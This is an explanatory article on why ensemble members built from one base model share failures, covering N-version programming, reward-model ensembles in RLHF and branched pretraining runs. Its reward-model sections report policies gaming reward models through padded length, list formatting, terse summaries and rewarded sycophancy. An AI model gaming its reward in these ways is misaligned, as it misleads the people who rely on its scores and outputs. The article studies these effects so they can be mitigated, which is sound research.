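# Making diverse ensembles from one base model to reduce shared failures

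## Why several models can fail together, and how it is measured

An ensemble is a set of predictive models, called members, that all receive the same input, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one answer. Random forests, for example, average many decision trees, and researchers have trained several neural networks for one task since about 1990. When one member is wrong, the others may be right, so the combined answer can still be right. This benefit disappears on shared failures, which are inputs where several members are wrong together, so how much an ensemble helps depends largely on the number of shared failures.

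Ensembles usually combine numbers or probabilities by averaging them, and answers picked from a list by majority vote, which takes the answer that most members give. A vote does not always beat the best member. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, put yes/no questions to two trios of older language models, one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series and one from Meta's Llama 2 and 3. The vote mostly scored between the best and the worst member, on average 3.7 percentage points below the best GPT model and 10.5 below the best Llama model. When the two weaker models in a trio give the same wrong answer, they outvote the strongest even if it is right.

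### Why build all members from one base model

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on narrower data, usually for much less time, for example to make it follow instructions.

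A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Training with the same recipe but two different seeds gives networks with different weights and, usually, similar accuracy.

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights. Training moves downhill. A basin is a connected region where the loss stays low. Two runs from different starting weights will usually end in different places, but several short fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint may never leave the basin where they started.

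Pretraining a large model occupies many processors for weeks or months, and an ensemble of five separately pretrained models costs about five times as much as one model. Software engineers face the same problem when they write several versions of a program for reliability. The time and resources required grow at least linearly with the number of versions, according to *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024). A cheaper alternative is to pretrain one model, called the base model, and derive every member of the ensemble from it. Each model derived from the base model, by further training or by changing its weights, is a variant. The saving comes entirely from the variants' shared pretraining, but they may well make the same mistakes too.

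### What correlation does to an average

Take M members that each predict a number. Suppose that each prediction scatters around its expected value with variance σ², and that any two predictions have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of M variances of σ² and M(M−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/M]

With ρ = 0, the variance is σ²/M, so a hundred members cut it to a hundredth. With a positive ρ, adding members shrinks only the second term. At ρ = 0.5, five members bring the variance down to 0.6σ² and a hundred members to 0.505σ². Adding members can't bring it below ρσ², so past a handful of members, lowering the correlation helps more than adding others.

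The formula covers only the scatter of the members around their expected value. If that expected value is wrong, for example because every member learned from the same faulty data, averaging does not reduce that error.

Accuracy levels off in the same way. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) analyzes a simple case with yes/no questions. Each model assigns log-odds to the right answer, and these follow a bell curve across questions. All models have the same mean and variance, and every pair has the same correlation. When the models are uncorrelated and their log-odds are added up, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of models grows. With any positive correlation, accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%. For models that are each right 90% of the time and have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives 95.1% with five models and 96.5% with infinitely many.

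Shared errors hurt majority votes even more visibly. Suppose five members each err on 10% of questions with two possible answers. The vote is wrong when at least three members err. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%, and four or five errors add another 0.05%. The vote is therefore wrong on about 0.86% of questions, less than a tenth of a single member's error rate.

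If half of each member's errors instead fall on inputs where all five fail, the vote is always wrong on those inputs, which make up 5% of the total. On the remaining 95%, the members err independently at a rate of about 5.3% each, which adds vote errors on another 0.13% of all inputs. The total is about 5.1%, so the ensemble makes six times as many mistakes even though each member is as accurate as before. Going from five members to eleven would cut the ensemble's error to 0.03% if all errors were independent, but only from 5.1% to 5.0% when half are shared.

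Errors are correlated when members fail together more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. If two members each have a 10% error rate and fail independently, they fail together on 1% of inputs. In the half-shared case, any two members fail together on 5.3% of inputs. If each input is scored one for wrong and zero for right, the correlation between their errors is about 0.47.

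### Disagreement and error

If members must differ to be useful, it is tempting to measure how much they differ and leave it at that. For one kind of error this is exactly right. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, considered members that predict a number, with the squared distance from the true value as the error and the average of the members as the ensemble's prediction. A few lines of algebra then give an identity:

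ensemble error = average member error − average disagreement

Disagreement here means the squared distance of each member from the ensemble's prediction, averaged over members. Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The ensemble predicts 10.5, and each member is 2.5 away from that, so the disagreement is 6.25. The ensemble error is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. If the members had predicted 13 and 14 instead, both would be too high, so their errors would not cancel. The average error would be 12.5 and the disagreement only 0.25, leaving an ensemble error of 12.25.

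Since disagreement can never be negative, the ensemble is never worse than its average member under these assumptions. Disagreement can also be computed without knowing the correct answers, which makes it attractive as a warning signal. However, Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that while large disagreement on an input guarantees a large average error there, small disagreement does not guarantee a small one, because members that all make the same mistake do not disagree.

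The identity also shows that making the members more varied helps only if their disagreement increases by more than their average error. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on a toy function from 200 examples and withheld a different 40 examples from each network, which made the networks less alike but gave each one less to learn from. The ensemble error was the same as with nothing withheld. In other settings, withholding examples raised or lowered the error.

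In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extended the decomposition to many other losses, provided that the combining rule suits the loss. These include cross-entropy, the loss on which language models train, for which the rule is a normalised geometric mean of the members' probabilities. They concluded that ensemble builders should not maximise diversity, because it trades off against the members' accuracy. They also found that no such subtraction holds when an answer is scored only as right or wrong, where the effect of diversity depends on which answers are correct.

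Suppose three ensemble members answer six yes/no questions by majority vote, and each member gets two wrong. If all three miss the same two questions, they never disagree and the vote is wrong twice. If two members are wrong on each of three questions, the members disagree three times and the vote is wrong three times, so the ensemble does worse despite more disagreement. The vote gets all six right only if exactly one member is wrong on each question, even though member accuracy is the same in all three cases.

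### Spread and shared failure

For language models, the natural counterpart of disagreement is the spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. It is zero when all members predict alike. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses the spread to split a model's avoidable loss into two parts. (Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly.) The visible part is the spread, which the ensemble recovers. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that the ensemble still has, including the errors that all members share. The paper calls it invisible because comparing the members with one another cannot reveal it.

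Across several families of open models, they found that the spread shrinks slowly with size, by roughly 8 to 13% for each doubling of the number of weights. The invisible portion shrinks faster, so an ensemble of larger models removes a larger share of its members' error. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss. They also measured how the spread falls when members share part of their training, a result best discussed alongside language models that split off partway through training.

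Members of an ensemble can have a large spread in their predictions and still fail on the same questions. Suppose two members face a yes/no question, and one gives the right answer a probability of 45% while the other gives it 5%. The spread is large, at 0.51 (in the natural-logarithm units of the loss), but both members answer wrongly. On an easier question, they give the right answer 95% and 93%, so both are correct and the spread is practically zero. The pair looks diverse when the spread is averaged over the two questions, even though the members share every error.

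A high average spread is evidence that the members differ in detail and that pooling their probabilities lowers the loss. It is weak evidence that they fail on different inputs, and even weaker evidence that they don't share the rare, severe failures that someone might build the ensemble to catch. The inputs that cause those failures contribute so little to an average over all text that the members could all fail on every one of them without noticeably changing the spread.

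A count of shared failures doesn't show whether the models gave the same wrong answer, which matters when questions have more than two possible answers. If three of five members are wrong and the other two are right, the right answer still gets the most votes when the three wrong answers all differ, but loses when they are the same. Agreement when both err is how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the questions they both get wrong. On a four-option question with equally plausible wrong options, chance alone would produce agreement one time in three. Real questions often have one especially plausible wrong option, which raises agreement even between models with nothing in common. The chance baseline is therefore too low, and a comparison with unrelated models is more informative. The measure is useless on yes/no questions because two wrong answers always match. Researchers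 have found agreement well above chance among today's language models.

### The same hope in software

Software engineers had the same hope before neural-network ensembles became common. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. If versions fail independently, the chance that all fail at once shrinks exponentially as versions are added. Three versions that each fail once in a thousand runs would all fail together once in a billion runs. The method was in use by the mid-1980s, for example in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 airliner, which ran two separately written programs and disconnected when their outputs diverged. This catches any fault except one that both programs share.

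John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. All 27 programs then ran on one million further random inputs, and a program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

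Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently. The excess is 100 standard deviations, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults. In Knight and Leveson's table, one program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine, in California, failed on all of them.

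About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places, or that testing removes the mistakes unique to one program and leaves the common ones. Either explanation would also apply to neural networks.

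Knight and Leveson noted that their result concerned one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and that it meant N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Proponents of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot settle the matter for very reliable systems. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, independence predicts a joint failure once in a trillion runs, and no test campaign is long enough to check that.

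*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Each of 23 models from several developers tried to implement the original specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The main cause was a geometric mistake that recurred across developers and languages. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

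Voting helped nonetheless. Over all 17,296 possible trios, the average number of failures was 131, against 387 for a single program, and 68% of the trios never failed. These averages overstate the benefit, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for over half of the single-program average, and two sound programs easily outvote a bad one if they don't share its mistakes. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. More than half of the single programs never failed, so voting could not improve on them.

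### What members can share

The students of 1986 shared a specification and some schooling. Neural networks can share a great deal more, from nothing but the data to every weight:

- The training data and the recipe. Each member has its own pretraining run with its own seed.
- An early stretch of pretraining. The members follow one path up to a branching point and then continue separately, for instance on the same data in a different order.
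- All of pretraining. Each member starts from the same finished checkpoint, and fine-tuning can then move any of its weights.
- The pretrained weights themselves, frozen in place. Members differ only in an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen ones.
- Every weight, apart from a perturbation. Someone takes one trained model and adds a little random noise to its weights, with no further training.

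With each step down the list, a member takes fewer resources to make but can differ less from the others. The first five cases follow roughly this order. They start with reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers, because researchers have directly compared reward models from separate pretraining runs with ones that shared a run.

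## Reward models from one pretraining run or from five

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward, that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models because paying people to grade every response during training would be slow and expensive. They usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a "head" that outputs a single number. They then fine-tune the model on preference data, in which people compared two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one.

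The usual training loss treats the difference between two rewards as log-odds. If two responses get rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the second is:

1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂))

If a reward model scores one response a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer that response. A three-point lead means 95%. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made. Since only the differences between scores matter, two reward models can make the same prediction for every comparison even if one scores all responses to some prompt five points higher. We therefore have to adjust the scores to a common level before we take the lowest or median score of several models.

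The policy is the language model that writes the responses. In best-of-n reranking, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead changes the policy's weights so that high-reward responses become more likely. It usually also penalizes drift from the starting policy, measured by how much the current and starting policies' probabilities differ.

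Both methods search for high rewards, and a response can get a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width across responses. Then, on average, half of the top response's lead in reward over a typical response is error, and that lead grows with the number of responses searched. RLHF adds a second problem, because it moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the preference data, where the reward model may be badly wrong. At some point, true quality falls while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. If several reward models made different errors, an ensemble of them would be harder to exploit.

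### Twenty-five reward models per task

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving got poor results from reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, first posted in December 2023. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). T5 is an older family of Google language models. The five runs at each size differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. No run got through the whole corpus, so each saw different text from the same source.

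They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models, each from a different pretraining run, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five from the same run. Both have the same number of members and use the same preference data, so a difference between them comes from the pretraining.

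In the three tasks, the policy summarises Reddit posts (TL;DR), writes a digital assistant's next reply (Helpfulness), and summarises news articles (XSum/NLI). In XSum/NLI, the reward model scores only whether the summary agrees with the article. The researchers combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last method lowers a response's score when members disagree about it.

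They judged the results with a single larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this evaluator scores the new response above one from the policy before reranking or RLHF. The evaluator may share the ensemble members' errors because it has the same architecture and training data, so they repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data.

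### Equal accuracy and different choices

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data, so accuracy alone gave no reason to choose one over another. At the largest size, they predicted the human choice 71.4% of the time on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models, and 69.2% of the time on Helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

They differed much more when they had to pick the best of many responses. Given 64 summaries of one post, two of the largest reward models chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not. Picking at random would give under 2%. For the smallest models, the figures were 59% and 30%. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced more variety in the larger models, but never as much as separate pretraining did.

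The scores of the chosen summaries also show how much a single reward model overestimated the improvement. At the largest size, a summary picked from 64 scored 2.21 points above a random one according to the reward model that picked it. The improvement was 1.96 points (11% smaller) when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points (24% smaller) when scored by reward models from other runs. RLHF widened these disagreements further because it tuned the policy to one particular reward model.

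### What separate pretraining was worth

The win rates below are for best-of-n reranking with the mean as the combining rule, from 64 responses on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | One pretraining, five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
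| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

In every row, the pretrain ensemble did best and the single model did worst. The fine-tune ensemble's gain over a single model was about two fifths of the pretrain ensemble's gain on TL;DR and between half and 70% of it on Helpfulness. The Helpfulness result is good for a method that needs four fewer pretraining runs. In the evaluation with PaLM 2, single models were also worse on both tasks, and pretrain ensembles beat fine-tune ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference between the two kinds of ensemble on Helpfulness was not statistically significant.

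The rule for combining scores mattered less than which reward models were in the ensemble. For the largest pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, win rates under the four rules ranged from 88.3% (minimum) to 90.0% (mean). The cautious rules did slightly better only for the smallest reward models.

In RLHF, the clearest differences appeared with small reward models and a weak drift penalty. On Helpfulness, halving the weight of the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 let the policy chase the reward harder. With a single model of the smallest size, the evaluator's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35, which is plain reward hacking. With a fine-tune ensemble it fell from 1.50 to 0.04, and with a pretrain ensemble only from 1.75 to 1.22. At the largest size, the advantage of separate pretraining could almost vanish. With the weakest penalty on TL;DR and the mean as the rule, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.37 and 2.36,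 against 1.73 for a single model. (Equal penalties do not guarantee equal drift, so this comparison is rough.)

On the factuality task, both kinds of ensemble helped only a little and performed almost equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that when only factual agreement is rewarded, writing very little is a simple way to score well, because a short summary contains few claims that could be wrong. Every reward model scores such summaries highly, whatever its seed.

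### Hacks that no ensemble stopped

The researchers then looked for changes in the text itself. They trained policies with RLHF against the pretrain ensemble, the more diverse kind, and against each of its members, and found five habits that ensembling did not prevent:

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
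- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length with the ensemble, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became much shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. This happened with the ensemble and with every member.

An ensemble usually flags doubtful cases well near the boundary between better and worse responses, because its members place that boundary slightly differently. But far from the training data, the members can all extend the same trend. Suppose people chose slightly longer summaries a little more often, and five reward models learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. For a summary with ten extra sentences, they add between 8 and 12 points, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The members disagree ten times as much as they did over one extra sentence, but every combining rule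 in the study still rewards the padding. A rule would have to subtract more than seven standard deviations from the mean to cancel the added points.

This explanation fits the preference for length, because the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones. It fits the preference for lists less well, since lists were equally common in both groups. The reward models may have learned to favour something that tends to come with lists, or the tendency may stem from pretraining. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because all five runs used the same architecture and drew on the same corpus. It tested only the effect of changing the seed, and members that also differed in other ways might have shared fewer of these tendencies.

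### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

Two months earlier, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n reranking. The ensemble members all shared one pretrained model from the open Pythia family. The seed changed only the starting weights of the new head and the order of the training data, so these were fine-tune ensembles, the type that did worse in the Google study.

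They compared the mean with two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the cautious rules showed no overoptimisation. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The mean did overoptimise with flipped labels. In RLHF, the cautious rules also needed a small drift penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered its final score.

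The main difference is the source of the ground truth. Coste and colleagues used no human labels to train their reward models. Instead, a larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training data and later graded the policies. This allowed them to measure overoptimisation exactly, but only as disagreement with the gold model. If the gold model overrates lists, a policy that turns everything into a list counts as a success. The set-up therefore misses any error that the small reward models share with the gold model, and the errors that survived in the Google study were shared ones.

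The flipped labels probably helped the ensembles too. Random mistakes in the data don't all push in the same direction, so they may affect networks trained with different seeds differently, and combining the networks then removes part of the damage. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, which push every member of the ensemble the same way. Subtracting the variance has some advantage over subtracting a standard deviation, since variance grows with the square of the disagreement. In the example of the padded summaries, subtracting half the variance would stop rewarding extra sentences only after the fiftieth.

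Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models, but they disagree about whether the remaining hacks matter. The Google study provides better evidence on this question because it used human preferences and examined the policies' outputs.

### What later work has found

The conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it has held up. The advantage of separate pretraining has received less attention, partly because much of the later work on reward models tried to reduce the compute and memory that ensembles need, usually by having members share more weights. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, ten members use one frozen copy of Gemma, a small open model from Google, and differ only in their heads. This cuts storage from about 90 gigabytes to 9, and the ten heads together have only 20,480 trainable weights. All ten members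 score a response from the same internal representation, so none can detect a flaw that this representation misses. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than members with only their own heads.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the members' scores, including how much they disagree, cannot reveal an error that all members share. They write each member's score as the true quality of the response plus an error. If the quality of a response were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement would be the same, but the shared error would be different. Telling the two situations apart requires an outside measurement of quality.

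They also derived a limit on how much an ensemble can overstate the quality of the response it scores highest among K. If large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the expected overstatement, apart from a constant for each prompt, is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. With a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, going from one member to five lowers v by 40% and the limit by 23%. Going from 16 responses to 256 raises the limit by 41%, which more than cancels that reduction.

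In tests with real reward models from three families, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the tests measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model's scores is indistinguishable from an error that all members share. In a second test, the reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging five models' scores picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model, and no other combining rule was measurably better. The answers came from a very weak policy that was right only 3% of the time, so these results may not carry over to stronger policies.

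Some shared errors appear even in reward models with different base models and developers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, four of them among the best available. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they began with an admission of doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, it favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. An ensemble of these five would probably reward flattery too. However, the oldest model overrated long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, underrated them. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but these came from a change in the training data, not from a change of seed.

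Raters are one source of such errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the ideal case of unlimited preference data and a reward model flexible enough to fit them perfectly. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model learns to reward agreement. More pretraining runs would not help, since every ensemble member would accurately fit the same biased preferences.

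Another source is the base model, and a study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, indirectly supports the Google finding on this point. They had reward models score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but even then a gap remained between a third base model, Qwen, and the other two. Ensemble members that all start from one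 base model would share its bias, and their agreement would make that bias look like a human preference.

New labels can supply the outside information that an ensemble lacks, especially if people rate the kind of response the policy has learned to write. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this by retraining the reward model over several rounds, with a gold model in place of the human raters. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three, and some overoptimisation always remained.

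## Language models that split off partway through training

The T5 reward models shared either all of their pretraining or none of it. Developers can also share only part of it, by copying a partly trained model several times and continuing to pretrain each copy separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much the copies differ depending on when they split. They also tested adapters and a training bonus for disagreement, and asked when several models are a better use of computing power than one larger model.

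### Pooling the predictions

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities that S members give a token and takes the S-th root. It then divides by a constant, Z, so that the results for all tokens add up to one:

pooled probability of token y = [q₁(y) × q₂(y) × … × q_S(y)]^(1/S) / Z

Suppose only two tokens are possible. One member gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 50% each. The roots are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224, so Z is 0.894 and the pooled probabilities are 75% and 25%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. If that is the first token, the members' average loss is 0.399 and the pool's loss is 0.288, so the spread is about 0.11. If it is the second token, the losses are 1.498 and 1.386, and the spread is still about 0.11.

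The spread is the same whichever token comes next because it equals −ln Z, which depends only on the members' predictions. Taking the negative logarithm of the formula turns the root of the product into the members' average loss and the division by Z into "+ ln Z". A plain average of the probabilities would give 70% and 30%. Its loss would be 0.04 below the members' average if the first token came next and 0.29 below if the second did, so we would need to know which token came next to calculate the benefit.

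Larger ensembles have more spread, up to a limit. If the members' predictions are fairly close, an ensemble of S members has about 1 − 1/S of the spread of a very large one, which is half for two members and 80% for five.

The spread is small relative to the members' avoidable loss. The largest models in the study with separate pretraining runs were three 9.7-billion-weight models from an open family called Delphi. Their average loss on recent web text was 0.446 per byte. The best model tested on this text had a loss of 0.334, so the unavoidable loss can't be much higher than that. If it is 0.334, the avoidable loss is 0.113, and a large ensemble of such models would recover 14% of it. The figure falls to 9% if the unavoidable loss is at the low end of the estimates. So even members with separate pretraining runs share more than 85% of their avoidable loss, and branching reduces the small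 part they don't share.

### Branching a run at four points

The branching experiment needed many complete training runs, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used very small models that read text one byte at a time. In English, a byte is usually one character. There are only 256 possible bytes, so these models need few weights for their vocabulary. The researchers trained six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million weights, on web pages selected for educational quality. Each run used 200 bytes of text per weight.

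At each model size, branches started as copies of one parent run after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes of training text per weight. Each branch then finished training on the parent's remaining text in a different order, with all of its weights free to change. An independent model trained from the beginning with different starting weights and a different data order. The share of spread kept is the spread between the parent and a branch, divided by the spread between the parent and the independent model.

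| Branching point (bytes per weight) | Training shared | Spread kept, five larger sizes | Spread kept according to the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 90–95% | 92% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 83–89% | 83% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 66–70% | 66% |
| 125 | 62.5% | 25–38% | 30% |

The measurements in the table come from held-out text of the kind used in training. The law comes from the same models' predictions on recent web text:

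share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Here b is the branching point and T is the full length of training, so b/T is the fraction of training that the members share. The exponent is close to one half, so the loss of spread grows roughly as the square root of this fraction, and sharing four times as much training nearly doubles the loss. The loss grows by far the fastest at the start of training. Sharing the first 0.5% removes 8% of the spread, while going from 50% to 60% removes only another five percentage points.

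A difference in either starting weights or data order seems to be almost enough by itself to produce the full spread, if it arises early. The earliest branches started from the parent's weights but still kept at least 90% of the spread in the five larger sizes. Independent runs that differed only in their starting weights had nearly as much spread as runs that also differed in data order.

Late branches also ended up with weights very similar to the parent's. The correlation with the parent's final weights was 0.94 to 0.97 for the latest branches and 0.37 to 0.58 for the earliest. This fits the idea that late branches stay in one basin, which researchers have examined more directly in image classifiers.

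The law can't hold all the way to complete sharing, where the members are identical and have no spread, because it would still give them 14% of the spread. It also rests on little data, with only one parent, one independent model and one branch per branching point at each size. At the smallest size, the earliest branch had 4% more spread than the independent model, so the researchers left that size out of the fit. Their checks at shorter training lengths suggested that b and T matter separately, not just through their ratio, so the law's numbers may change for longer or shorter runs.

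The largest of these models is also very small by current standards. Across the five larger sizes, the share of spread kept by the latest branch rose from 25% in the smallest to 38% in the largest. Late branching might therefore reduce spread less in large models than the law predicts, but the evidence for this trend is weak because there is only one pair per size.

### What five members cost

If five members share a fraction f of their training, the shared part costs f full runs and the separate parts cost 5(1 − f), for a total of 5 − 4f. The law then gives the following trade-off, assuming that what held for pairs also holds for five members:

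| Training shared | Cost in full runs | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 77% |
| 25% | 4 | 54% |
| 50% | 3 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 18% |

The last row is an extrapolation by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, since their latest branching point was at 62.5%.

These ensembles have less spread for their training compute than fewer independent models would. By the 1 − 1/S rule, four independent models have 94% of the spread of five, three have 83% and two have 63%. The compute for three full runs can therefore train either five members that share half their training and keep 37% of that spread, or three independent members that keep 83%. Two independent models have more spread than five that share a quarter of their training, and take half as much compute to train. Fewer members also take less compute to run.

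Branching makes more sense if the compute budget is below two full runs, or if the shared part of training is already done. A developer who kept a checkpoint from 90% of the way through a finished run can add four ensemble members using 40% of the compute of a full run.

The table doesn't support definite conclusions about shared failures, because the experiment measured only spread. It is also a poor guide to what fine-tuning can add. Fine-tuning with different seeds gave ensembles of T5 reward models a good part of the benefit of separate pretraining, but those models were learning a new task, while the byte-level branches continued training on the original one.

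### Adapters on a partly trained model

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also froze the parents at 125 bytes per weight and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining text, with different seeds and data orders. These pairs had only a quarter to a half of the spread of ordinary branches from the same checkpoint, and 9% to 18% of the spread of independent runs.

An adapter's rank determines how many trainable weights it has. The highest rank tested was half the width of the model's internal representation, which is very high for an adapter, but adapter pairs at that rank still had less than half the spread of ordinary branches. Raising the rank made the individual members better at every model size but did not reliably make them more diverse. The spread increased clearly in the largest of the five models and fell slightly in the smallest.

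Pooling did not make up for the adapters' weaker predictions. At every size and rank, two pooled adapters had a higher loss than a single copy of the parent that continued training, updating all its weights. This makes the adapter ensemble hard to justify, at least for predicting text.

The test may be somewhat unfair to adapters. They started with a new optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, while the ordinary branches kept the parent's. The researchers also chose the adapters' learning rate at the smallest of the five sizes and kept it for the others. These choices may explain some of the difference. People also mostly use adapters to teach a finished model something new, not to complete its pretraining.

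### Rewarding disagreement

One remedy for ensemble members that agree too much is to reward them for disagreeing. In 1999, Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed negative correlation learning, which penalises networks during training for making the same errors. Making members more varied had already worked for decision trees. Giving each tree a random sample of the data makes the individual trees worse, but varies them enough that the ensemble improves.

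Results for neural networks are mixed. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, mostly with four members each. They added a loss term that either rewarded or penalised disagreement, in four versions and at various strengths. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. With larger networks, of ordinary size for image classification at the time, it made 61% of the ensembles worse and made no significant difference to another 29%. Penalising disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

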